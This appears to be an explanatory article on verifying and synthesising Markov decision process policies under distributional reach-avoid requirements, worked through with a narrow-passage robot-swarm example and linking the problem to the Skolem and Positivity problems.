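# Certified verification and synthesis of MDP policies against distributional reach-avoid requirements

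## What is a distributional reach-avoid requirement, and what is a certified policy?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves in steps, partly by choice and partly by chance. It has a finite set S of states and a finite set Act of actions, some of which are available in each state. For each state s and action a available in s, the transition function δ gives a probability distribution δ(s, a) over the next state. For a robot on a grid with a slippery floor, the states are the cells, the actions are the moves left, right, up and down, and the floor makes the result of each move random.

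A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or controller, is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it assigns a probability to each available action based on everything that has happened so far. Under a memoryless policy, these probabilities depend only on the current state. Fixing a memoryless policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where each state has a single probability distribution over its successors.

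A distributional requirement on an MDP constrains how the probability distribution over its states changes over time. The usual questions about an MDP instead concern its runs, the random sequences of states it produces, such as how likely a robot is to reach its charger or how much reward it collects on average. Under a distributional reach-avoid requirement, the distribution must enter a target set and stay inside a safe set until it does. For example, 90% of a robot swarm must reach the goal, with never more than 10% in the danger zone on the way. A certified policy comes with a computer-checkable proof that it meets such a requirement.

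S. Akshay, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Tobias Meggendorfer and Đorđe Žikelić gave the problem its present form in *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024), presented at IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence.

### From random runs to a stream of distributions

Let μ be a probability distribution over the states, so that μ(s) is the probability of being in state s. Suppose that a memoryless policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Then the distribution one step later, for which the usual notation is M^π(μ), gives each state s′ the probability

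M^π(μ)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ(s) · π(a | s) · δ(s, a)(s′).

For each state s′, the formula adds up the probability flowing in from every state s and action a. Each contribution is the probability in s, times the fraction of it that takes action a, times the chance that a leads from s to s′. Applying the map repeatedly to an initial distribution μ0 gives the stream μ0, μ1, μ2, and so on.

The stream of distributions from μ0 under π is deterministic, even though two runs from the same state under the same policy will usually differ. *Distributional Reachability for Markov Decision Processes* (Gao, Abate and colleagues) writes the update as a row vector times a matrix, which makes it look like any other discrete-time system in control theory. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) goes further and treats the MDP itself as a deterministic system. The states of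 that system are distributions, and each choice of action probabilities leads from one distribution to exactly one successor. The system therefore has an infinite state space, whereas the original MDP has a finite one.

The numbers μ(s) can be read as the probabilities for one system whose exact position is unknown, or as the shares of a large population in which every member moves by the same rules. Most of the motivation for distributional requirements comes from the population reading, and the standard example is a robot swarm. One could model a swarm by listing the position of every robot, but a hundred robots with three possible places each have 3^100 joint states, about 5 × 10^47, while the distribution over the three places is three numbers. Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, point out that the joint state space grows exponentially with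 the number of agents, while the size of the distribution does not depend on that number. They add the most important qualification for real swarms, which is that in a finite population of N agents the actual shares fluctuate around the calculated ones by an amount on the order of 1/√N.

The running example in the 2024 paper by Akshay and colleagues is a swarm of robots on a grid of two rows and four columns. All robots start in the top left cell, and one cell is an obstacle. Robots move to neighbouring cells, but in some cells only 90% of them get through and the other 10% stay put. At least 90% of the swarm has to reach the goal cell, and at no point may more than 10% of it be in a restricted part of the grid. The restricted part could be, for example, a narrow path through which only a few robots can pass safely at a time. Other grids in the paper include cells where a strong current carries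 every robot along and cells where robots can slip sideways as they move.

The older examples come from biochemistry. *Reasoning About MDPs as Transformers of Probability Distributions* (Korthikanti, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2010) models a dose of insulin as a distribution over places in the body: blood plasma, the fluid between cells, the site where the body uses the drug, and further states for drug not yet absorbed or already cleared. One step is ten minutes. The concentration at the site of use must never exceed a toxic level of 2.1 µg/ml, and it must stay above an effective level of 1.4 µg/ml for long enough to have a benefit. For a body weight of 60 kg, these limits come to 0.020 g and 0.013 g of drug at that site, so each is a simple bound on one entry of the distribution. The choices in this MDP represent the body's switching between a normal and a saturated mode rather than anyone's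 decisions, so the model checker has to consider every permitted sequence of switches.

*Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Genest and Vyas, 2018) gives a yeast example that is closer to control. Each cell has a high, medium or low concentration of a stress protein, and the substrate under each cell, saline or sorbitol, determines how the share of cells at each level changes in the next step. On saline, for instance, 20% of the low cells become high. The task is to keep the share of high cells between a quarter and a half.

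### The narrow passage

A three-state system illustrates every definition. All agents start in A and can reach the goal G only through a passage X. In A, an agent can either "go", which takes it to X, or "stay". From X it moves to G in the next step, and it never leaves G. With distributions written in the order (A, X, G), the initial distribution is μ0 = (1, 0, 0). The requirement is that at least 90% of the agents reach G, and that until then X never holds more than 10% of them.

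If everyone goes at once, the goal has the whole population after two steps, but after one step the whole population is in the passage. So the agents have to trickle through. Suppose that each agent in A tosses a biased coin at every step and goes with probability 0.1. One step later a tenth of the population is in X. In the step after that this tenth arrives in G, and a tenth of the remaining 0.9 enters the passage. The stream runs like this:

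| Step t | Share in A | Share in X | Share in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.039 | 0.613 |
| 22 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.891 |
| 23 | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.902 |

From step 1 on, μ_t(A) = 0.9^t, μ_t(X) = 0.1 · 0.9^(t−1) and μ_t(G) = 1 − 0.9^(t−1). The share in the passage peaks at exactly 10% at step 1 and falls steadily after that. Since 0.9^22 is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1, the share in G first exceeds 90% at step 23, and the policy meets the requirement.

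The distributions over three states form a triangle with corners A, X and G. The safe distributions are a thin band along the side from A to G, and the target is a small triangle in the corner G. The stream starts in corner A, jumps to the edge of the band, and then moves toward G in a straight line, with each step shorter than the last.

If the policy instead goes with probability p, the largest share in the passage at any step is p, so any p above 0.1 breaks the safety bound. The share in G after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)^(t−1). Every positive p up to 0.1 meets the requirement, but smaller values take longer to reach the target. With p = 0.05, the policy reaches it at step 46.

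A policy can do better if it can take account of where the other agents are. Suppose each agent in A goes with probability 0.1/μ(A), or with certainty once μ(A) is 0.1 or less. Then exactly a tenth of the original population enters the passage at every step, and the share in G reaches 0.9 at step 10. No policy is faster, since the first agents arrive at step 2 and at most a tenth can arrive per step. This policy is distributionally memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and the current distribution over states. Akshay and colleagues describe such policies as a compact way for the agents to "communicate" their positions to each other. In practice, somebody has to supply the current distribution to each agent, while the plain memoryless policy needs only the coin.

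### The exact requirement

A distributional reach-avoid requirement is defined by a target set T and a safe set H, both sets of distributions. An MDP satisfies the requirement from μ_0 under a policy π if, for some step i ≥ 0, μ_i is in T and every earlier distribution μ_0, …, μ_{i−1} is in H.

The definition sets no deadline, so a stream that takes a million steps satisfies it as well as one that takes ten. It also doesn't constrain the stream after step i, so a swarm that gathers at the goal and then returns to the danger zone still meets the requirement. This cannot happen in the narrow passage, because nobody leaves G, but in general one has to build a model that keeps the swarm at the goal or ask for a different property. The 2023 paper on distribution transformers treats only safety, which requires the stream to stay in H forever. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025), in *Omega-regular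 Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, extend the approach to richer patterns in time, for example that the share in some state must return to at least 0.249 infinitely often.

Since there are infinitely many distributions, a computer needs a finite description of T and H. The usual one is affine. Each set consists of the distributions that satisfy finitely many inequalities of the form

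c0 + c1 · μ(s1) + … + cn · μ(sn) ≥ 0,

or the same with > in place of ≥, where the c's are fixed numbers. In the narrow passage H is 0.1 − μ(X) ≥ 0 and T is −0.9 + μ(G) ≥ 0. Affine sets cover more than caps on single states. They can compare two regions ("more agents in the north than in the south"), and they can bound an average such as the expected length of a queue or the mean energy use of a sensor network, since an average over states is a weighted sum of the shares. What they cannot express is a free alternative. "Ninety per cent at one depot or ninety per cent at the other, no matter which" is a union of two affine sets, and no single list of inequalities that must all hold describes it.

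Whether an inequality is strict can decide whether a policy meets the requirement. With p = 0.1 the passage holds exactly 10% at step 1, so the policy satisfies "at most 10%" but not "less than 10%". Lowering p to 0.09 satisfies both, and the policy then reaches the target at step 26. The 2024 method accepts both kinds of inequality, unlike the same group's earlier method for safety.

The exact initial distribution is often unknown, so the problem includes a set Init of possible initial distributions, which is also affine. The problem has three versions. In the unit version, the requirement must hold from one given μ0. In the existential version, it must hold from at least one distribution in Init, which suits an operator who can choose where to deploy the swarm. In the universal version, it must hold from every distribution in Init, which makes the guarantee robust to uncertainty about the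 true start within that set.

Suppose that in the narrow passage example, Init contains every distribution with an empty passage and at most half of the agents already in G. If agents go with probability p = 0.1, the universal version holds, because the passage never receives more than a tenth of the agents in A, and the worst start is (1, 0, 0). With p = 0.2, the unit version from (1, 0, 0) fails because 20% of the agents enter the passage in the first step. The existential version still holds, but only because of the start (0.5, 0, 0.5), from which the passage fills to exactly 10% and the agents reach the target at step 9. Every other start in Init breaks the bound. With p = 0.3, that start breaks it too, so the existential version fails.

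In the 2024 formulation of the universal problem, a single policy must work from every initial distribution in Init. The 2018 paper posed existential and universal questions for safety, and its universal question asked only whether each initial distribution has some policy that works for it. The 2024 version suits cases where the same program must go into every robot before anyone knows where the robots will be.

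### Verification, synthesis and what a certificate adds

In policy verification, the policy is given, perhaps by an engineer or a learning algorithm, and the task is to compute a certificate that it meets the requirement. In policy synthesis, only the MDP and the requirement are given, and the task is to compute a policy together with a certificate. For the narrow passage, verification means proving that p = 0.1 works, while synthesis means finding p = 0.1, or some other rule that works, and proving it. Both tasks have unit, existential and universal versions. Akshay and colleagues call the pair of policy and certificate a certified policy.

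A certificate is a finite object that lets a checker prove mechanically that the requirement holds. For distributional reach-avoidance, it consists of a set of distributions that the stream does not leave before reaching the target, and a function whose value decreases until the stream reaches the target.

Testing, by contrast, cannot prove that a policy meets the bound. Suppose an engineer simulates the narrow passage with 1,000 robots that each go with probability 0.1. The calculated share in the passage at step 1 is exactly 10%, but the simulated number varies around 100 with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and nearly half of all simulated swarms put more than 100 robots into the passage. The engineer cannot tell from a handful of runs whether p is within the bound or slightly over it. More runs reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, and they cover only the starting positions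 that the engineer tried.

Calculating the stream of distributions is much better than sampling, and in an example this small, 23 rounds of exact arithmetic prove the unit version. But if the stream has not reached the target after a million rounds, it might still do so later. Deciding whether it ever will is, in general, as hard as the Skolem problem, a problem about powers of matrices whose decidability has been open for decades. The universal version must also cover infinitely many initial distributions.

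A certificate also separates finding a proof from checking it. The search may rely on heuristics and a complicated solver, and may take hours. Whoever receives the result need not trust the search or the policy's designer, because the check uses only the MDP, the requirement, the policy and the certificate. This is useful when mistakes would be serious, because a regulator or customer can repeat the check before the swarm flies.

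If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may still be correct. Akshay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and, because the general problem is so hard, aim for a method that may fail to return an answer but whose answers are always correct.

The proof covers only the model, with the numbers in it. Suppose the real passage is muddy, and one agent in five gets stuck in X for an extra step. With p = 0.1, the share in the passage at step 2 is then 0.09 from new arrivals plus 0.02 from agents that got stuck, or 11%, and the requirement fails. The certificate is still a valid proof for the original model, in which no agent gets stuck.

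## How does it differ from the probability that a single run succeeds?

In the muddy passage, where one agent in five gets stuck for an extra step, every agent still reaches G with probability 1. The muddy and original passages therefore can't be distinguished by asking only whether an agent reaches G. That question is much easier to answer than the distributional one.

The single-run probability is the probability that a random run reaches a goal state before an unsafe state. Its goal and unsafe sets contain states of the MDP, whereas the target set T and the safe set H of a distributional reach-avoid requirement contain distributions over those states.

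### Computing the single-run probability

Write x(s) for the highest success probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states. In every other state the policy picks the best action, so

x(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′).

The simplest way to solve these equations is value iteration, which starts with x = 0 everywhere except in the goal states and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, x(s) is the highest probability of succeeding from s within k steps, and it rises towards the true value as k grows. For a fixed memoryless policy, an average weighted by the policy's action probabilities replaces the maximum, and the equations become linear.

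A linear program gives the same answer. It minimises the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) ≥ 0 and, for each remaining state s and each action a available there, x(s) ≥ Σ_{s′} δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′). The program has about as many inequalities as the MDP has state-action pairs, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the single-run problem can be too. Akshay and colleagues point this out when they contrast it with the problem they study.

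Suppose the narrow passage is icy instead of muddy, and 5% of the agents that try to cross fall into a ditch D and stay there. G is the goal and D is unsafe. Then x(X) = 0.95, and since an agent in A can stay or go, x(A) = max(x(A), x(X)). Value iteration sets x(X) to 0.95 in the first round and x(A) to 0.95 in the second, and nothing changes after that. But every x(A) from 0.95 to 1 satisfies the equation, because an agent that stays in A keeps whatever value A has. The true probability is the smallest solution, 0.95.

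To maximise the probability that a run reaches a set of states, it is enough to consider memoryless policies that never randomise. The original narrow passage has only two such policies, "everyone stays" and "everyone goes", and neither meets the distributional requirement.

### Certificates for the single-run probability

Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute these probabilities, contain bugs, and most use rounded arithmetic. Researchers have therefore developed certificates for single-run probabilities as well.

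Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derived their certificates from the linear program and Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear inequalities has no solution. The certificates can prove that every policy, or that some policy, succeeds with probability at least λ, or at most λ. For a statement about every policy, the certificate lists one number per state. For a statement about some policy, it lists one nonnegative number y(s, a) per state and action, which one can read as the expected number of times a run takes action a in state s.

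Their conditions assume that every policy eventually ends in the goal or in failure. An agent that stays in A forever does neither, so a preprocessing step must first merge such waiting loops into single states, which removes the "stay" action in the icy passage. The certificate for "some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95" is then y = 1 for going from A and y = 1 for crossing from X. Checking it means confirming that no state's outflow exceeds its inflow (A has the 1 that starts there, X the 1 that arrives from A) and that the flow into G, 0.95 · 1, is at least 0.95. Funke and colleagues also showed how to read off from such a certificate a part of the MDP that suffices for the bound, although finding the smallest such part is NP-complete even for Markov chains without cycles. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier,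 Chau and colleagues, 2025) added a certificate for the merging step, with an implementation, and extended the approach to several requirements on runs at once.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, work directly with the equation for x on any finite MDP, without merging. Numbers x(s) are upper bounds if the right-hand side of the equation, evaluated at x, is at most x(s) in every state s. This is because the true probabilities are the equation's smallest solution, which by a standard fixed-point theorem is at or below any such x.

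Lower bounds are harder to certify, because it is not enough to reverse the inequality and require x to be at most the right-hand side. In the icy passage, x(A) = 1 and x(X) = 0.95 satisfy the reversed inequality, although no policy succeeds with probability above 0.95. The certificate therefore includes a second function r, an upper bound on the distance to the goal in steps. It is 0 in goal states. Elsewhere r(s) must be at least 1 more than the smallest r among the successors of s, counting only actions for which the expected value of x after the step is at least x(s). Wherever x is positive outside the goal, r must be finite. If x(A) = 1, going to X lowers the value to 0.95, so only staying in A counts, and no finite number satisfies r(A) ≥ 1 + r(A). If x(A) = 0.95, going to X also counts, and r(X) = 1 and r(A) = 2 meet all the conditions.

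Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that these certificates are sound, and used the proof to generate a checker that computes with exact fractions. The code that reads files and builds the MDP from a model description remains unverified. They also extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates. On their benchmarks, many certificates computed with ordinary floating-point arithmetic were invalid because rounding errors broke the inequalities. Exact policy iteration and value iteration with safe rounding together certified 396 of 447 instances. Computing a certificate usually took less than a minute for MDPs with up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out above ten million states. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on MDPs with up to about a million states.

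Supermartingale certificates play a similar role for systems with infinitely many states, such as a robot under a neural-network controller. These certificates are functions on states whose expected value decreases along runs.

### Where the two readings come apart

Suppose a system has two states, L and R, whose occupants swap places at every step, and half the population starts in each. Every run visits R at step 0 or step 1, so the single-run probability of reaching R is 1. The distribution, however, is (0.5, 0.5) at every step. R never holds more than half the population because the two halves are there at different times.

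In the narrow passage, the two criteria disagree in the opposite direction. If X counts as unsafe because the requirement restricts it, the single-run success probability is 0 under every policy, since every run that reaches G passes through X first. Yet the policy that goes with probability p = 0.1 meets the distributional requirement at step 23. If X counts as safe, the single-run probability is 1 for every positive p, including p = 1, which fills the passage to 100%. Under either labelling, the single-run probability is the same for p = 0.1 and p = 1.

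The numbers y(s, a) in a Farkas certificate add up visits over all steps, so they don't show what share of agents is in a state at each step. In the narrow passage, each agent that goes spends exactly one step in X, so the total is 1 for every positive p. With p = 0.1, for example, the shares of agents in the passage at successive steps are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which sum to 1. The 10% cap limits each of these shares, but the linear program uses only their total.

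### From a single run to the distribution

If no run ever leaves the goal states, a single-run guarantee implies a distributional one. Suppose that under some policy a run from μ0 succeeds with probability at least p.

A run that succeeds is never in an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, and it stays in the goal afterwards. So at every step t, only the other runs can be in unsafe states. Their total probability is at most 1 − p, so μ_t(unsafe) ≤ 1 − p.

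Let p_t be the probability that a run has succeeded by step t. All those runs are in the goal at step t, so μ_t(goal) ≥ p_t. Each successful run succeeds after finitely many steps, so p_t rises towards the full success probability, which is at least p. Therefore, for every threshold q below p, there is a step t at which μ_t(goal) ≥ q.

So a policy meets the requirement "at least q in the goal, and never more than c in unsafe states until then" whenever p > q and p ≥ 1 − c. In the swarm example, where q is 90% and c is 10%, any single-run probability above 0.9 is enough. A fixed-point certificate for that probability then also proves the distributional requirement, and a linear program can find the policy. In the icy passage with the ditch as the unsafe state, a population that goes with probability 0.1 at each step has p = 0.95. The ditch never holds more than 5%, and the share in G, which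 is 0.95 · (1 − 0.9^(t−1)), passes 90% at step 29.

The threshold must be strictly below p. In the original narrow passage, for example, p is 1, but the share of runs in G approaches 100% without reaching it. The example with two swapping states shows that we must also assume runs stay in the goal.

The converse fails because different agents can be in the unsafe states at different steps. The best general lower bound on the single-run probability is μ_i(goal) minus the sum of the unsafe shares at all steps before i. In the narrow passage with X unsafe, the share in G at step 23 is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 0.902. The shares in X up to step 22 add up to the same number, so the bound is 0, which is also the true value. If the unsafe states are absorbing as well, as when a crashed robot never moves again, a run that is in the goal cannot have been in an unsafe state earlier. A share of 90% in the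 goal then implies a single-run probability of at least 0.9, and the two readings of the goal threshold differ only when the single-run probability equals the threshold exactly.

### Why the usual logics do not help

Checking the distributional reading with an existing model checker would require a formula that expresses it. The standard specification language for MDPs and Markov chains is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its central operator, P≥q(φ), holds in a state if a run from that state satisfies φ with probability at least q. Single-run reach-avoidance with probability at least 0.9 is written P≥0.9(¬unsafe U goal), where U means "until". PCTL* extends PCTL by allowing more complicated conditions on runs inside the operator.

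Such a formula allows different runs to reach the target at different steps. P≥0.9(eventually G) means that, with probability at least 0.9, the run is in G at some step. The distributional requirement needs a single step at which the probability of being in G is at least 0.9. For the swapping states, with R in place of G, a run is in R at some step with probability 1, but the highest probability of being in R at any one step is 0.5.

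With a deadline, PCTL* can still express the distributional requirement by stating that 90% is in G at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to the deadline. Without a deadline, the list would be infinite. According to Akshay and colleagues, *A Logic of Probability with Decidable Model Checking* (Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko, 2006) showed that PCTL* can express neither distributional reachability nor distributional safety.

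Combining several conditions on runs does not help either. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, note that linear programming can handle several avoidance thresholds at once, each with its own probability. But requiring at least 90% of runs to avoid X would keep at least 90% of the agents in A forever.

The logic that Beauquier and colleagues designed has explicit variables for time, which can stand outside the probability operator. For a fixed policy, the narrow-passage requirement reads

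∃t: P≥0.9(in G at t) and, for all t′ < t, P≤0.1(in X at t′).

For Markov chains, their procedure decides a large class of such formulas for all thresholds outside a few small intervals, whose total length the user can make arbitrarily small. In Lanotte and Beauquier's version for MDPs, in *A Decidable Probability Logic for Timed Probabilistic Systems*, each probability operator means "there is a policy under which the probability is ...", so two operators in one formula may refer to different policies. Under this reading, the formula above is already true at t = 2 in the narrow passage, because all agents are in G at step 2 under the policy "everyone goes" and X is always empty under the policy "nobody goes", even though no single policy does both.

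The 2025 paper on omega-regular specifications by Akshay and colleagues avoids the difficulty by building its formulas from statements about whole distributions, such as "at least 90% are in G", rather than about individual states.

### Chance and mass

A probability in an MDP can describe a random choice that sends everything one way, or the proportion in which a quantity splits. Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues (2025) call these the chance and mass interpretations in *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*. They observe that the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities can each be interpreted either way, which gives four combinations.

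In their example, all the mass starts in one state. Action a leads to state q1 or q2 with probability 0.5 each, and action b leads to q1 with probability 0.1 and to q2 with probability 0.9. The policy plays a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. If the policy's choice and the transitions are both mass, then after one step 26% of the mass is certain to be in q1 and 74% in q2. If both are chance, all the mass ends up in q1 with probability 0.26 and in q2 with probability 0.74. If the policy's choice is chance and the transitions are mass, the mass splits 50–50 between q1 and q2 with probability 0.4 and 10–90 with probability 0.6. If the policy's choice is mass and the transitions are chance, 40% of the mass follows a and 60% follows b, but each block moves as a whole, and the probability that all the mass lands in q1 is 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05.

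| Policy's choices | Transitions | Example | Can some policy reach the target with a given probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | One robot | Polynomial time, from a single starting state |
| Mass | Mass | A large swarm | At least as hard as the Skolem problem |
| Mass | Chance | A gambler splits a fund over several games, each with one outcome | #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem) |
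| Chance | Mass | An exam board draws one paper for all candidates, and known shares get each grade | Undecidable if one action applies in all states |

Tsai and colleagues introduce the two mixed cases and give an algorithm for each. Any answer the algorithms return is correct, but they can fail to find one.

The policy p = 0.1 works for the narrow passage because each agent tosses its own coin. Suppose instead that an operator tosses one coin per step and radios the same order to everybody. Each agent's action probabilities are the same as before, but the whole population enters the passage the first time the coin comes up "go". The population then exceeds the 10% cap with probability 0.1 at step 1, and with probability 1 eventually.

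The same problem can arise in the transitions. In the icy passage, suppose that the agents still toss their own coins, but all agents in the passage at a given moment either cross together or fall together, depending on the wind. With probability 0.05, the first tenth of the population falls into the ditch. The share in G can then approach 90% but never reach it, although each agent's own chance of success is still 0.95.

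### Which reading suits which system

For one robot that has to reach its charger without ever driving into a stairwell, the single-run probability is the natural measure. The distributional view can still be useful for one robot if someone has to act at a fixed time without knowing where the robot is. Suppose a robot alternates between L and R and is equally likely to have started in either. The robot is certain to visit R, but a technician who checks R at any fixed step has a one-half chance of finding it there.

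For a population, distributional requirements suit limits on how many members are in one place at the same time, such as the capacity of a corridor or the concentration of a drug at one site in the body. They treat the share of members in each state as equal to the probability of that state, which is only approximately true for a finite population.

A distributional requirement is unsuitable when each member of the population suffers harm separately. Suppose the passage is a radioactive corridor and the 10% cap is meant to protect the robots. The policy p = 0.1 meets the requirement, but every robot that reaches the goal has received a dose. An engineer should instead limit the probability that a given robot ever enters the corridor.

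## Which cases can be settled by direct calculation, and which may be undecidable?

If the policy is memoryless and the initial distribution is known, calculating the sequence of state distributions usually settles quickly whether the policy meets the reach-avoid requirement. But for some Markov chains with as few as six states, no known method is guaranteed to give an answer. The obstacle is an unsolved problem in number theory.

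### Calculating the stream

Starting from μ0, one computes μ1, μ2 and so on, and checks whether each distribution lies in the target set T or the safe set H. The answer is "yes" as soon as a distribution lies in T, if all earlier ones lay in H. The answer is "no" as soon as a distribution lies in neither set. In the narrow passage, p = 0.1 gives "yes" at step 23, and p = 0.2 gives "no" at step 1. The calculation runs forever only if the stream stays in H and never enters T.

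The arithmetic should be exact, because with p = 0.1 the passage holds exactly 10% at step 1, and a rounding error in the last digit could make this look like a violation. Exact numbers get longer with each step. With p = 0.1 they gain one decimal place per step, which is manageable over 23 steps. With p = 0.000001 the policy is still correct, but it needs about 2.3 million steps to reach the target, and by then the shares have about 14 million decimal places.

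In most cases a calculation can also prove that a stream never reaches T, because the stream of a finite Markov chain approaches either a single limit distribution or a repeating cycle of distributions. This follows from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, the numbers that determine whether its powers grow, shrink or oscillate. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2024) proves that no eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, and that those with absolute value exactly 1 are roots of unity, which means that some power of each equals 1.

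Suppose that agents live in three rooms arranged in a circle. At each step, an agent stays put with probability 0.6 and moves to the next room with probability 0.4. If everyone starts in room 1, the share of agents there is 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.2832 at steps 0 to 4, and it approaches one third in the long run. Room 1 never holds exactly a quarter of the agents. At step t, its share differs from one third by at most (2/3) · 0.53^t, which from step 4 on is less than 1/12, the difference between a third and a quarter. The shares at steps 0 to 3 are not a quarter either.

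This works whenever the limit is not on the boundary of T. If the limit distribution strictly satisfies the inequalities of T, as (0, 0, 1) does in the narrow passage, the stream must enter T at some point. If the limit lies at a positive distance from T, the stream can enter T only during an initial stretch whose length we can calculate. If the limit lies exactly on the boundary, the argument is not enough. For example, Room 1's share of the agents approaches a third, but we can't determine from this argument whether it ever equals a third.

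### The Skolem problem

In a linear recurrence sequence of order k, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the k terms before it. The Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the previous two, have order 2. The Skolem problem is to find an algorithm that takes the weights and the first k terms and decides whether any term is zero.

The shares in a Markov chain are sequences of this kind. In the example with three rooms, take the difference between the share in room 1 and one third at step t, multiply it by 3 · 5^t, and call the result u_t. The values are 2, 4, 2, −20, −94 and so on, and they satisfy

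u_{t+2} = 4u_{t+1} − 7u_t.

Room 1 holds exactly a third of the agents at step t if and only if u_t = 0. When divided by 7, the terms u_t leave remainders 2, 4, 2, 1, and then 4, 2, 1 repeating forever. The remainder is never 0, so no term is zero and room 1 never holds exactly a third of the agents.

Conversely, one can turn any recurrence into a Markov chain. Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Reachability problems for Markov chains*, showed that an algorithm for deciding whether the probability of being in a given target state after n steps ever equals a given number r would also solve the Skolem problem. Vahanwala (2023), in *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains*, turned a sequence of order k into a chain with k + 1 states, where the best earlier construction needed 4k + 5.

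Vahanwala's transition matrix M is a sum S + D. The matrix S sends every agent to the same distribution s, whatever state the agent is in. The matrix D is a small disturbance with SD = DS = 0, so when one multiplies out (S + D)^t, all the mixed products vanish. Since S^t = S, what remains is

M^t = S + D^t.

Vahanwala then chooses D so that one entry of D^t equals η · u_t / ρ^t, where η and ρ are positive constants. The probability of being in the corresponding state at step t is then r + η · u_t / ρ^t, where r is that state's share under s, so it equals r exactly when u_t = 0. The probability in the circle of rooms has the same form, with r = 1/3, η = 1/3 and ρ = 5.

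The distribution s can be any distribution with no zero entries, so r can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Akshay and colleagues use r = 1/4 in their 2024 paper on certified policies. Their hard case has one initial distribution, a safe set that contains every distribution, and the target μ(s1) = 1/4. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state, so the same case shows that deciding whether a suitable policy exists is at least as hard as the Skolem problem.

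Real requirements use inequalities such as "at least 90%" rather than exact equations, but this doesn't make the problem easier. In Vahanwala's chain, the share falls below r at some step exactly when the sequence has a negative term. Deciding whether a sequence has no negative terms is the Positivity problem. Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, explain why it is at least as hard as the Skolem problem. If an integer sequence v_n satisfies a linear recurrence, so does v_n² − 1, which is negative exactly where v_n is zero.

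Fixing more of the distribution makes the problem easier. Kannan and Lipton's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether the stream ever reaches a single target distribution, such as exactly 20% in one state, 30% in another and 50% in a third. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (Bacik and Varonka, 2026) covers the cases in between, where several linear equations must hold at the same step, and gives algorithms for targets with enough equations relative to the dimension of the system. With a single equation, the problem is equivalent to the Skolem problem.

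### Hard, but not proved undecidable

Showing that a problem is undecidable requires a proof that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. No one has found such a proof for the Skolem problem, or an algorithm that solves it, and it was still open in November 2026 according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, 2026).

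To prove that a linear recurrence sequence reaches zero, it is enough to compute the term that is zero. Proving that it never does is harder. By a theorem of Skolem, Mahler and Lech, the zeros always consist of finitely many regular progressions, such as every sixth term, and finitely many scattered ones. Mathematicians can compute the progressions and bound the number of scattered zeros, but they have no general bound on how far out these can lie. One sequence of order 3, for example, has zeros only at positions 0, 1, 4, 6, 13 and 52.

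Algorithms for the Skolem Problem exist for sequences of order up to 4. Those for rational numbers date from the 1980s, and *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (Bacik, 2025) extended them to all algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients). Order 5 is open. For the Positivity Problem, algorithms are known up to order 5, and one for order 6 would imply theorems about how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers that are beyond current number theory.

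For Markov chains, the difficulty therefore begins at around six states. Aghamov and colleagues showed that a very wide class of questions about the stream is decidable if at most three of the nonzero eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Every chain with up to four states qualifies, because one eigenvalue is always 1. They also showed that, for chains with five states, it is decidable whether a given share ever equals r. With six states, this question includes the Skolem problem for order 5. The narrow passage has only three states, so these questions are always decidable for it under a memoryless policy.

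Some results go further but depend on unproved conjectures. Cramér's 1936 conjecture implies that the gap between a large prime p and the next prime is at most a constant times (log p)². *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) proves that the Skolem problem is decidable at every order if a similar bound holds for a class of "good" primes, which includes almost all primes. If a sequence had a zero extremely far out, the numbers around that position would contain too few good primes to satisfy the bound, so no such zero can exist if the bound holds. This assumption is stronger than Cramér's original conjecture, which concerns the gaps between all primes.

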